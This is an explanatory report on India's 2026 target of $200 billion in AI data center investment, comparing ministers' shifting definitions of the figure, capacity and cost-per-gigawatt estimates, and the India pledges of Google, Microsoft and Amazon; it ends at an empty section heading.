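# India's target of $200 billion in AI data center investment

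## The February 2026 announcement and where India started

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the country's target of $200 billion in AI data center investment on February 17, 2026. Data centers house the servers that run websites, payment systems and artificial intelligence, and India had little data center capacity for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Vaishnaw discussed the target in an email interview with the Associated Press while New Delhi was hosting an international AI summit. Roy (2026) reported in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* that the government hoped for as much as $200 billion over the next few years. At a press briefing the same day, Vaishnaw gave a figure of more than $200 billion within two years, according to ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in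 data centres* (2026).

The minister gave AP several reasons for wanting the money. He wanted India to become a hub for AI and "a major provider of AI services in the near future". He said countries of the Global South, the poorer nations of Asia, Africa and Latin America, already saw India as a trusted partner that could offer open and affordable AI. Vaishnaw also said the technology had to produce measurable results for large numbers of people and that "AI must not become exclusive". This last argument fits the government's own computing program better than the $200 billion, because a data center that Google or Amazon builds for paying customers widens access to AI only for those who can afford it.

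Roy connected the figure with pledges of $15 billion from Google over five years, $17.5 billion from Microsoft over four, and $35 billion from Amazon by 2030. These add up to $67.5 billion, about a third of the target, though Amazon's pledge is for expanding its Indian business in general. The same report mentioned a long tax holiday for data centers, a government pool of more than 38,000 AI chips that startups and researchers can share, and a plan to retrain workers whose jobs AI might disrupt.

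The India AI Impact Summit, held from February 16 to 21, helps explain why so many promises came together. It was the fourth in a series of government summits that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety, and the first in a developing country. By 2026 the emphasis had moved from safety to practical uses and investment. More than 20 national leaders came, as did the heads of Google and OpenAI, and chief executives discussed investment with governments at a round table. This gave companies good reason to announce Indian projects that week, and the host government good reason to add them up. Some of the promises predated the summit, including Google's, announced in October 2025, and Microsoft's, announced that December.

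In 2020, Vaishnaw's ministry had already drafted a national policy aimed at "making India a Global Data Centre hub", according to a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau. The paper put India's data center capacity at about 499 megawatts. Sen (2025) noted in *Building India's Data Centres* that the policy was still a draft in September 2025.

Not everyone in the government wanted as much computing capacity as investors would pay for. Less than three weeks before the AP interview, the finance ministry published its annual review of the economy, the Economic Survey. *Economic Survey flags power, water, GPU bottlenecks* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported the ministry's warning that power, finance and especially water remained "binding constraints" in India, so AI facilities would compete for them with households and industry. The ministry's economists concluded that India had a stronger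 case for small, task-specific AI models that could run on modest hardware. They also named Japan, Vietnam and the Malaysian state of Johor as rivals for the same investment.

### What a data center is and who builds one

Sen divides a data center into six parts: servers, storage, networking equipment, power supply, cooling, and the land and building around them. Cables and switches connect the servers, which stand in racks, to each other and to outside networks. Electricity comes from the public grid, with batteries and diesel generators as backup because even a short outage can destroy data or damage equipment. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system removes. Sen estimates that in an Indian data center with a lot of AI work, about half the power goes to the computing chips, a quarter to cooling, and most of the rest to storage, networking and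 losses in power conversion.

The industry measures the size of a data center by the power it can draw. Power is a better basis for comparing sites than server count or floor area, because one server may do many times the work of another. It is also what a builder has to secure from the grid. A small local facility may need 50 kilowatts, while a very large one needs 100 megawatts (MW) or more. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW.

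Sen estimates how many AI chips a data center can power by dividing half its capacity by 700 watts, the maximum draw of Nvidia's widely used H100. By that rule, one gigawatt could power roughly 714,000 H100s. Newer chips draw more power, so the number would be lower today.

Surveys measure data center power differently, however. Sen counts all the power a data center needs to run, while the property consultancy Knight Frank counts only IT capacity, the power available to the computers. The ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness. Sen assumes 1.6 for India, at the cautious end of a range that starts at 1.3. At that ratio, a facility with 1 GW for its computers needs about 1.6 GW in total, so Sen's figure for it would be about 60% higher than Knight Frank's.

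An AI data center is a facility designed for the heavy computation that AI requires. Industrial Economist's *India hosts only about 3% of global data centres* reported that the Economic Survey defines it in much the same way. It differs from an ordinary data center mainly in its chips. Ordinary data centers run mostly on general-purpose processors, which suit email, payments and company records, while AI work depends on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. Racks packed with GPUs draw far more power and give off far more heat. Fans and chilled air used to be enough to cool the equipment, but operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips or immerse the equipment in it. AI work also makes a site's electricity demand swing more sharply, which is harder on the grid.

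The boundary is loose in practice, because one site can hold both kinds of equipment and the big cloud companies sell both kinds of service. India's turn to AI was also very recent. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* (2026) attributes 78% of the capacity that customers leased during 2025 to AI, up from 23% the year before. These leases include space not yet built. Most of the data center capacity standing in India at the start of 2026 was therefore built when AI made up a minor share of demand.

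Each project involves several kinds of companies and public bodies. The most powerful customers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing worldwide, renting out computing power and storage over the internet. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Sen says hold 87% of the market for rented computing infrastructure. They build some data centers for themselves and rent space in others.

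The owners of those other buildings lease out space, power and cooling, which is called colocation. They include NTT of Japan, STT GDC of Singapore and Indian firms such as CtrlS, Sify and AdaniConneX. Colocation, driven by demand from hyperscalers, brings in 85 to 90% of revenue for the major Indian developers, according to *Data Centres* (2025), a study by the Indian credit rating agency ICRA. Indian builders' plans therefore depend heavily on what a few American companies decide to rent. Leasing also means that the owner and the tenant can both announce the same building.

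Power suppliers include grid companies and solar and wind developers that sell electricity directly to large users. India's central government sets income tax and plans the national grid, while the states compete for projects by offering cheap land and relief from electricity and property duties. According to Knight Frank, a developer may need as many as 30 clearances, covering land use, environment and security.

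Vaishnaw's ministry says that private companies build, own and run most data centers and choose the sites, and that the government pays no subsidy to set them up, as NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW* reported in August 2026. The subsidy claim can be true only of the central government, because Karnataka, Uttar Pradesh and other states offer subsidies for land and construction.

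### India's capacity at the start of 2026

At the end of 2025 India had about 1.6 GW of data center capacity in operation, by Knight Frank's count, up from 296 MW in 2016. On March 18, 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister in Vaishnaw's ministry, told Parliament that capacity had grown from 375 MW in 2020 to more than 1,500 MW in 2025, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity quadruples to 1500 MW since 2020* (2026). KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives the highest estimate, about 1.9 GW for the financial year that ended in March 2026. The Economic Survey gives two lower figures for the middle of 2025, 1,280 MW and about 1.4 GW. A fair estimate for when Vaishnaw spoke is 1.5 to 1.6 GW.

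The location of this capacity is less certain than the total. The table compares Knight Frank's figures with the breakdown the ministry gave Parliament, as reproduced in Indian Infrastructure's *India's data centre capacity has grown from 375 MW in 2020*.

| City or region | Property survey, end of 2025 (MW) | Ministry's reply to Parliament, 2025 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai and Navi Mumbai | 767 | 790 |
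| Chennai | 192 | 305 |
| Delhi region | 175 | 76 |
| Bengaluru | 170 | 182 |
| Hyderabad | 151 | 152 |
| Pune and Kolkata | 168 | 15 |
| Total | 1,622 | 1,520 |

Both columns show about half the country's capacity in Mumbai, and they nearly agree on Hyderabad, but they differ widely on Chennai, Delhi and Pune. The ministry took its numbers from "industry sources", not an official census, so they can't settle which column is closer. Capacity is concentrated in a few cities in both columns. KPMG puts about 90% of it in Mumbai, Chennai, Bengaluru and the Delhi region, while Knight Frank's figures give the same four 80%.

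Geography and regulation explain much about where India's data centers are located. Mumbai is India's financial center, and the central bank requires certain financial data to stay in the country. The city is also the main landing point for the undersea cables that carry internet traffic abroad. Chennai, on the opposite coast, has cables toward Southeast Asia. Data centers in the Delhi region serve government departments and banks. Hyderabad is inland, away from coastal storms. Amazon accounts for 46% of the city's operating capacity.

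Knight Frank recorded 371.5 MW of new capacity in 2025, up from 361.6 MW in 2024. At that pace, adding one gigawatt takes more than two and a half years. Not every city had an obvious shortage of space. In Mumbai, only about 7% of the space for lease was empty in 2025. Vacancy was higher in Chennai and Hyderabad, at about 17% and 23%, partly because new buildings had opened faster than tenants moved in.

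### A fifth of the world's data?

Supporters of the build-out often say that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data centers. The Economic Survey repeated the comparison in January 2026. One of these figures is much more reliable than the other.

India's share of world data center capacity is small, but estimates of it differ because they use different world totals. Sen puts the share at 1%, dividing India's 1.2 GW in April 2025 by a world total of 114 GW. ICRA puts it at about 3% for March 2025, using almost the same Indian capacity but a world total of only 42 GW. One likely reason the totals differ is that market surveys often leave out the very large facilities that companies such as Meta build for their own use.

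The Survey's own figure of 3% is less reliable. It refers to the number of data centers, not their power, and comes from Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry. Nasscom counted around 150 data centers out of 11,000, which is only 1.4%. A count is also a poor measure of capacity, since one data center may be two thousand times the size of another.

The origin and meaning of the 20% figure are less clear. A study by the rating agency CareEdge, cited in Businessworld's *India to procure 10000 graphics processing units by 2025*, already used it when India had about 0.9 GW of data center capacity. An Intel executive quoted by Firstpost also used it, and put India's share of data centers at 2%. *India's data centre opportunity*, from the government's investment agency, Invest India, instead gives 20% as India's share of data *consumption*. This differs from data generation,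 since a person who watches a film consumes a lot of data but generates very little.

*India's Untapped Data Goldmine* (Kumar, 2025) supports the 20% estimate with user counts, including 540 million on WhatsApp and 490 million on YouTube. These figures show how many Indians are online, but don't measure how much data they produce. The 20% probably roughly reflects India's share of the world's population, which is a little under a fifth.

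Kumar also argues that a country with 20% of the data should have at least 20% of the capacity. This does not follow even if the estimate is right, because companies build data centers where customers will pay for computing, and data can cross borders. Sen attributes India's low capacity mainly to weak demand at home. Rules keep some banking, health and security data in the country, but most Indian firms buy their computing from the global cloud companies, and much of the remaining data goes to facilities abroad. If Sen is right, the gap does not measure unmet need, and operators of new data centers would have to find new customers.

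The government was looking for those customers overseas. Two days before Vaishnaw's interview, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told an Indian news agency, "We invite the whole world's data to reside in India." The new tax holiday applies to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers.

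## What the $200 billion counts and how much capacity it would buy

Two Indian ministers spoke of $200 billion for data centers or AI between February and October 2026. Vaishnaw used the figure first, and Piyush Goyal, the minister for commerce and industry, was using it by August. Sometimes they meant investment they hoped to attract, and sometimes investment they said India had already been promised.

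| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What the figure referred to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Vaishnaw | Investment the tax holiday would bring, up to $200 billion | None |
| February 1 and 7 | Vaishnaw | The running total of data center announcements, then about $90 billion | "The coming months" |
| February 17, AP interview | Vaishnaw | Data centers, as much as $200 billion | The next few years |
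| February 17, press briefing | Vaishnaw | All layers of AI, from energy to applications, more than $200 billion | Two years |
| February 20 | Vaishnaw | Infrastructure pledges, more than $250 billion | Already made |
| Late August | Goyal | Commitments from large hyperscalers, about $200 billion | Already made |
| September 1 | Goyal | Investment coming into data centers, about $200 billion | None |
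| October 26 | Goyal | Potential data center investment, about $200 billion | Seven to eight years |

### How the figure changed

The figure first appeared on February 1, when the government presented its annual budget and proposed the tax holiday for foreign cloud companies. "It will bring in investment up to $200 billion," Vaishnaw said that day, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27* (2026). He also said companies had already announced $90 billion of AI data center and cloud projects, and he would not be surprised if the total passed $200 billion within months, according to Business Today's *Budget 2026* (2026).

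One of these claims is about the effect of a single tax measure, while the other is about a running total that includes projects older than the measure. If Roy was right to count the hyperscalers' 2025 pledges toward the $200 billion, the tax holiday can't have brought in all of it. Outside estimates of the holiday's effect were also below $200 billion. In *Budget 2026*, Agarwal (2026) cited experts who expected it to attract $70 billion to $100 billion. By September the property consultancy JLL credited it with more than $50 billion of foreign commitments, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026).

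The scope widened on February 17. The fullest text of the minister's summit remarks is *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026), a set of edited excerpts. In it, Vaishnaw said the "investment opportunity identified today" would probably exceed $200 billion over two years "across the five layers of the AI stack", the industry's term for everything an AI service depends on. The layers were applications, AI models, computing (the government's shared pool of chips), infrastructure (data centers) and energy. Under this definition, a solar farm or a medical app could count toward the $200 billion.

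Official accounts at the time applied the figure to AI investment broadly. *India’s AI Moment* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, described money flowing into India's "AI ecosystem". *India Expects Over $200 Billion AI Investment in Next Two Years* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, called it AI investment. Business Standard's *India eyeing $200 bn AI investments across stack layers in 2 yrs* (2026) used the phrase "investment commitments". A target for commitments is much easier to meet, since a company can commit money within two years and spend it over ten. Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected* gave the period as two to three years.

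The evidence from that day is weaker for the narrower reading, that the $200 billion covers only data centers. ThePrint mentioned data centers in its headline, but the sentence it quoted from Vaishnaw was about all five layers. In the AP interview, both the amount and "the next few years" were the reporter's paraphrase.

Vaishnaw himself described the figure both ways. He told the news agency ANI that the $200 billion was separate from venture capital for startups, according to Babushahi's *Over $200 billion AI investment expected in 2 years, asserts Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). During the summit, he also said the event had brought close to $200 billion for the infrastructure layer alone, as The Morung Express' *AI devices for educational institutions, $200 billion infra push* (2026) reported. Counting the venture money or leaving it out changes the total little, because Kariappa (2026), in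 *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, put it at about $17 billion. Energy could make a much larger difference, but PIB's account has no breakdown by layer. The minister probably had mostly data centers and the equipment inside them in mind.

Three days after the briefing, Vaishnaw announced that infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* listed among the week's pledges a $110 billion plan by the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, which could account for nearly half of that total. If the target was for pledges, India met it within the week. But ministers later described the $200 billion as still to come, which makes sense only if they meant money that companies actually spend.

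Goyal blurred this again on a visit to Japan in late August. He told his Japanese counterpart that India "already" had a commitment of about $200 billion from large hyperscalers, according to The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026). As worded, the claim looks wrong. The announcements listed in the same article total $78.5 billion, made up of $67.5 billion from the three American companies and $11 billion from Digital Connexion, a data center builder. Pledges by Reliance and other Indian companies could bring the total above $200 billion, but those companies aren't hyperscalers.

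A week later, after meeting data center executives in New Delhi on September 1, he spoke of future investment, telling reporters that "nothing less than USD 200 billion" could be seen coming into the industry, according to Telangana Today's *India can attract at least USD 200 billion into data centres* (2026). Bombay Chamber's written account of the meeting, *Union Minister of Commerce & Industry Shri Piyush Goyal Chairs CEO Roundtable*, was more guarded, describing around $200 billion as "potentially coming". IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry* (2026) called it an expectation. None of the three gave a date for the investment. JLL's regional head of data center leasing, who took part in the meeting, said the government was "targeting" $200 billion, according to Indian Infrastructure. The ministers themselves mostly used softer terms, calling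 it a hope, an opportunity or an expectation.

Goyal gave the longest deadline on October 26, at a business forum in The Hague. EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026) compared two Indian reports of his remarks, one giving the period as seven to eight years and the other as eight.

### The $90 billion already announced

It is unclear how far India had to go to reach $200 billion. Vaishnaw's ministry, MeitY, gave two starting figures in February, $70 billion and $90 billion, and accounts differ on whether to add them together.

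The official text, PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), put investment already under way at nearly $70 billion, "with an additional USD 90 billion in announced projects", for a total of about $160 billion. CRN Asia's *India proposes 20 year tax holiday to attract data centre investments* and Kariappa also gave the two sums as separate amounts. But at an event held by the chip company Qualcomm on February 7, Vaishnaw said that commitments stood at $70 billion and that "if we add the other announcements, the total is about 90 billion dollars" (ANI, *India's Data Centre Boom*, 2026).

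The lower total is more likely to be right. It comes from the minister's own arithmetic and agrees with what he said on budget day. It also fits the known pledges, since the three hyperscalers' $67.5 billion is close to the $70 billion, and Digital Connexion's $11 billion covers about half of the remaining $20 billion. The higher total would need roughly $80 billion of further pledges from before the summit. A July report by the Indian firm Rubix Data Sciences also put the whole pipeline, announced and under development, at nearly $90 billion, according to ChinaTechNews's *Here's how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026).

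India needed another $110 billion to reach the target if the starting point was $90 billion, or $40 billion if it was $160 billion. EconoTimes pointed out that the ministry had not said whether the $200 billion includes the earlier sums. Describing the $70 billion as "under way" also overstates progress if it consists mainly of the three hyperscalers' multi-year pledges.

### What the deadline changes

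Rubix put investment in Indian data centers between 2020 and 2024 at $13 billion to $15 billion in total, or about $3 billion a year. Investing $200 billion would take $25 billion a year if spread over eight years, about eight times the earlier rate, or $100 billion a year if spread over two, more than thirty times the earlier rate.

The fast version is also very large by world standards. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, put newly announced data center projects worldwide at more than $270 billion in 2025 (PIB's budget paper cites this figure). India would have to take in more than a third of that every year, starting from a very small share of the world's capacity. UNCTAD's figure also includes projects that companies have announced but may not build.

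JLL's forecast gives a better idea of what the industry expects. The consultancy estimated that India's growth would need about $110 billion in capital between June 2026 and 2029. If that means the end of 2029, spending would average $31 billion a year. At that rate, two years would bring $63 billion, and $200 billion would take about six and a half years. Companies could plausibly announce $200 billion of projects in two years, but not build them. Although JLL profits from a busy property market, its forecast supports Goyal's October timetable far better than Vaishnaw's February one.

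### The cost of a gigawatt

JLL expects $110 billion of investment to raise India's data center capacity from 1.6 GW to 6 GW. That is 4.4 GW of new capacity at $25 billion per gigawatt.

Two months later, the Indian credit rating agency Crisil published a forecast with what looks like a far lower cost per gigawatt. IANS's *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026) reported that Crisil expects 7.5 GW by March 2030, about 6 GW more than now, with investment of more than ₹3 lakh crore (₹3 trillion, or a little over $30 billion) over four financial years. That is $5 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt, less than a quarter of JLL's price.

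Most of the gap disappears once JLL's total is split into its parts.

| Part of the cost | JLL's total for 4.4 GW | Per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructing the buildings | $4 billion | $0.9 billion | 4% |
| Power, cooling and plumbing inside the site | $18 billion | $4.1 billion | 16% |
| Servers, racks and other computing equipment | $88 billion | $20 billion | 80% |
| Total | $110 billion | $25 billion | 100% |

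Power, cooling and plumbing cost more than four times as much as the buildings themselves. JLL's breakdown has no separate line for land, power stations or the transmission lines that bring electricity to the site.

Without the computing equipment, JLL's total falls to $22 billion, or $5 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Crisil's price. The ₹3 lakh crore in Crisil's forecast almost certainly excludes servers too, although IANS's account of the forecast doesn't specify this. Crisil was assessing the credit of companies that develop data centers and lease them out, and tenants in leased buildings usually bring their own servers. When Crisil compared India's development costs with those of other countries, it named land, construction and labor.

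Other forecasts also imply a low cost per gigawatt. KPMG projected in December 2025 that capacity would grow fivefold to more than 8 GW by 2030, with over $30 billion of capital spending, according to ThePrint. That is a little under $5 billion per gigawatt added. JLL earlier forecast 604 MW of new capacity by 2026 for $3.8 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics' *India's data center capacity to surge 66 percent by 2026*. That is about $6.3 billion per gigawatt. JLL's newer forecast is about four times as high per gigawatt because it includes the computers, which the older one very probably left out.

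The JLL and Crisil figures do not match exactly. JLL expects hyperscalers to build 1.4 GW for themselves by 2029. If Crisil counted such sites in its 7.5 GW but left their cost out of its ₹3 lakh crore, finished buildings would cost more than its figures imply, perhaps $7 billion per gigawatt, which is still far below $25 billion.

The $20 billion for equipment is less certain than the cost of the building, because it depends on what the servers do. JLL's figure is an average across AI work and ordinary cloud services. A site filled with the newest GPUs would cost more per gigawatt, and a site that stores company records would cost less. If AI takes a larger share of new capacity than JLL assumed, $200 billion will buy fewer gigawatts.

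Data center buildings cost less to construct in India than in many other countries, but the building is only a fifth of JLL's total. Crisil estimates that development costs are about one-fifth lower than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets, and Rubix puts construction 30 to 40% below the cost in China and the United States. The consultancy Turner & Townsend ranked Mumbai the second-cheapest region in the world for data center construction in 2025, according to NewsDrum's *Goyal chairs meeting on promoting ease of doing business*. If servers cost the same everywhere, Crisil's one-fifth advantage lowers the price of a complete data center by about 5%, and Rubix's by 8 to 12%. Lower running costs may matter more to a company choosing between countries. Crisil says cheaper development and electricity together let Indian owners charge rents 30 to 35% below those in similar markets.

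None of these forecasts is an official plan, and the forecasters wrote for different readers. JLL helps to arrange data center leases and advises property investors, so it gains when investors believe the market will grow. Its total includes spending by tenants, which is useful to readers who want to know what the whole industry will spend. Crisil writes mainly for banks and bond investors who lend to developers and need to know what those developers will spend. It reassured them that long-term contracts already cover nearly half of the planned capacity, but warned that the pace would depend on power connections, official approvals and how well developers manage their projects. KPMG sells advice to companies and governments, and Rubix sells business data.

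### Eight gigawatts or thirty-six

At JLL's price, $200 billion would buy 8 GW of working data centers. About $7 billion would go to the buildings, $33 billion to power and cooling, and $160 billion to computing equipment. India now has 1.6 GW, so the new data centers would bring its total to 9.6 GW, six times as much.

At Crisil's price, $200 billion would buy about 36 GW of data center buildings without computers. Filling them at JLL's equipment price would cost another $720 billion. Rubix expects 6.5 GW by 2030, Crisil 7.5 GW and KPMG a little over 8 GW, so $200 billion spent on buildings alone would pay for more than four times the capacity in the highest of these forecasts.

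Goyal's capacity goal also fits the higher price. On February 12 he called for India to have at least 10 GW by 2030, according to the government release reproduced in TaxGuru's *Reset Ambitions for Trillion-Dollar Tech Future by 2035* (2026). Adding 8.4 GW to the current 1.6 GW would cost about $210 billion with servers and about $46 billion without them. The match with $200 billion may be a coincidence, since the two figures came from different ministers. Still, they are consistent only if the $200 billion includes servers and arrives by 2030, rather than over the eight years Goyal mentioned in October.

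The same question about servers applies to company announcements. The builder AirTrunk alone plans to invest more than ₹3 lakh crore in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Hyperscale data centre specialist AirTrunk to invest Rs 3 lakh crore* (2026). That is as much as Crisil expects for the whole country by March 2030. AirTrunk may be including equipment or covering a longer period, or it may never spend the full amount. Its pledge may also overlap with those of its future tenants.

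Eight gigawatts is probably too high for the broader versions of the target. If a quarter of the $200 billion went to power plants, AI models and applications, the remaining $150 billion would buy 6 GW of data centers.

A long deadline also reduces the capacity that $200 billion would buy, because servers wear out or become outdated long before buildings do. Crisil mentions rising spending on replacements. Suppose companies spend $25 billion a year for eight years, and servers last five. In each of the first five years, the money adds 1 GW. From the sixth year, $20 billion a year goes to replacing the oldest servers, and the remaining $5 billion adds 0.2 GW. After eight years and $200 billion, India would have gained 5.6 GW.

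## What Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised

Only part of the $67.5 billion that Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledged in late 2025 is for data centers. Google's $15 billion is for a new hub, including the power lines and undersea cables that will serve it. Microsoft's $17.5 billion also covers training and day-to-day operations. Most of Amazon's $35 billion was for its shopping, delivery and other Indian businesses, but in June 2026 it added $13 billion for cloud computing and AI. With that addition, the three companies have pledged at most about $53.5 billion for computing infrastructure, a little over a quarter of the $200 billion target.

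### Google's hub in Visakhapatnam

On October 14, 2025, Google announced a plan to invest about $15 billion in India from 2026 to 2030 and called it the company's largest investment in the country so far (Google, 2025). The money will pay for Google's first AI hub in India, in Visakhapatnam, a port city of about 2.5 million people in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh. *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment* describes a data center campus with "gigawatt-scale" capacity, a landing point for several international undersea cables and a larger fiber-optic network. Google also plans new power lines, clean energy and energy storage with partners.

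Under an Andhra Pradesh government order, Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech will build more than 1,000 MW of capacity in phases for ₹87,520 crore (about $10 billion), according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). Google does not disclose the capacity of individual sites, The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reported. Three campuses are planned at Tarluvada, Adavivaram and Rambilli, on the northern and southern fringes of Visakhapatnam, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*.

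Google's figure is about $5 billion higher than the state's, probably because the state valued only the data centers and not the cables, fiber and energy projects. The state's $10 billion is still an odd price for 1 GW, since at JLL's prices a gigawatt costs $5 billion without computers and $25 billion with them. Google may plan to install only some of the servers by 2030, or its partners may pay for part of the buildings. Google also designs its own AI chips, which may cost it less than the equipment in JLL's average. If it is leaving some servers for later, the hub will need billions of dollars more to reach a full gigawatt of working computers.

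Google's original proposal included a request for about 2,091 MW of electricity, roughly twice the planned computing capacity, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster*. At Sen's ratio of total power to IT power, 1 GW of computers would need 1.6 GW. The remaining 0.5 GW or so may be a reserve or room for expansion.

Google is relying on two Indian groups. The Adani conglomerate will build the hub, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026) (the headline gives the $15 billion in Singapore dollars). Airtel, a telecom company, will set up a data center and a cable landing station jointly with Google, and lay fiber within and between cities, TelecomTalk reported. Google also gave the state a list of "notified partners" that includes Adani's power company. The state allotted the first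 480 acres to one of these partners, Adani Infra, rather than to Google's subsidiary, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam*. It is therefore hard to tell who will pay for what, and Adani's own pledges may include some of the same buildings.

The project had most of its land by the fall of 2026. On September 26, officials finished registering sale deeds for 267 acres at Tarluvada and 159 acres at Rambilli in the names of two project companies, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). The state also allotted 160 acres at Adavivaram on lease, from land held by its religious endowments department. The three sites total 586 acres, about a fifth more than the first allotment.

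Google broke ground in April 2026, which it said marked the start of the construction phase. AsiaOne reported that when Reuters reporters visited Tarluvada on August 3, earthmovers were at work and a hillside above the site had been cut into terraces of bare red earth. In October, excavators were clearing forest and farmland, according to New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Google's partners were still preparing the ground a year after the announcement, and work was continuing despite several lawsuits over water supplies and a nearby wildlife sanctuary.

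Alexander Smith, who heads Google's infrastructure and energy work in the Asia-Pacific region, gave the fullest timetable for the Visakhapatnam data center in an August interview with Business Standard, which Deshmukh (2026) summarized in *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*. Smith expected builders to finish the first phase within 24 to 30 months and the data center to start operating by the end of 2028. Google aimed to have every phase running within five years, which could mean as late as August 2031, after the period covered by its $15 billion pledge has ended.

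The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, said at a business summit on November 12 that the data center would be complete and open on August 15, 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Google's timetable allows for an opening ceremony around that date, but the hub would not be finished by then.

Google has since enlarged the plan. On December 1, 2026, the company and the state announced a plant in Visakhapatnam to assemble racks of AI computers, a logistics center to store equipment, and a three-year energy program that includes battery storage, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). These projects would help equip and power the hub but do not add computing capacity themselves.

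### Microsoft's four-year plan

In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for the calendar years 2026 to 2029, which it described as its largest investment in Asia. This is in addition to the $3 billion it announced in January 2025 and expected to finish spending by the end of 2026. Microsoft's pledges for 2025 therefore came to $20.5 billion, the total given by Das (2025) in *Microsoft steps up India AI game with $17.5 billion*.

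Das described the $17.5 billion as an investment in data centers, but Microsoft says the money is for cloud and AI infrastructure, training programs and "ongoing operations across India". Its announcement does not divide the money among the three. Operations could take a large share, because Microsoft counts under them its workforce of more than 22,000 people in India, some of whom develop products that it sells worldwide. If each employee cost the company $50,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the workforce would cost $4.4 billion over four years, about a quarter of the pledge.

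Microsoft did not say how much capacity it would build, as Das noted. Even if the whole $17.5 billion were spent on complete data centers at JLL's price, it would buy only 0.7 GW.

Microsoft already had cloud regions in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune, and plans to expand them. A cloud region is a group of data centers that serves customers from one area. A fourth region in India, called India South Central, was due to open in Hyderabad in mid-2026 and would be Microsoft's largest in the country. It has three availability zones, which are separate clusters with their own power and networks, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. Microsoft compares the region's size to two of Kolkata's Eden Gardens cricket stadiums.

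This new region is a poor measure of progress on the $17.5 billion pledge, because earlier budgets must have paid for much of its construction. Microsoft announced plans for the region in 2022, according to Baxtel, and by December 2025 expected to open it within months. If a new Microsoft region takes about four years from plan to opening, one first planned in 2026 would open around 2030, after the pledge period ends. Expanding an existing region should be quicker.

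### Amazon's $48 billion

On December 10, 2025, the day after Microsoft's chief executive announced the $17.5 billion, Amazon (2025) promised more than $35 billion "across all its businesses in India" through 2030. Those businesses include a large online store and delivery network as well as Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. The announcement mentioned AI, logistics, exports and support for small businesses but gave no figure for data centers. In April, Amazon (2026) counted about $300 million for its delivery operations and the safety and welfare of their workers as part of the $35 billion.

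Amazon also uses the word "investment" loosely. The nearly $40 billion it says it has already invested in India includes employees' pay as well as infrastructure. If its new $35 billion pledge follows the same definition, part of that money will go to wages.

Six months later, on June 25, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi. Amazon then announced another $13 billion to expand AWS data centers in Mumbai and Hyderabad, raising its total for 2026 to 2030 to $48 billion. Jassy said this total included "$21+ billion" for AI and cloud, according to The News' *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI* (2026). w.media's *Amazon to increase AI and cloud investments by US$ 13 billion* (2026) gave the same figure for the same period. Since $13 billion of the $21 billion was new, about $8 billion of the original $35 billion was for AI and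 cloud, and the other $27 billion was for the rest of Amazon's business.

Even that $8 billion may not have been new money. In 2023 Amazon had already pledged to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030 (*AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores*). Spread evenly over 2023 to 2030, that is $1.6 billion a year, or about $8 billion for 2026 to 2030. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the cloud part of the December 2025 pledge largely repeated the 2023 one. The $13 billion from June 2026 looks like new money. Adding the $12.7 billion to the $48 billion would very likely count some of the money twice.

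*Amazon Escalates India Bet With $35 Billion Investment Target*, from domain-b, described the $35 billion as an increase from an earlier target of $26 billion. Amazon presents the $35 billion as spending on top of the nearly $40 billion it had already invested, but the $26 billion probably included spending from earlier years, so the two targets probably aren't comparable.

Amazon is expanding in cities where it already operates, which should save time because it does not have to establish a new location, as Google does in Visakhapatnam. In Hyderabad, it owns almost half the working capacity. Amazon has not announced the new data centers' capacity in megawatts or their opening dates. At JLL's price, $21 billion would buy about 0.8 GW. The company was more precise about its retail plans for 2026, which included more than 20 new warehouses and over 100 delivery stations.

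### Two totals for the same three companies

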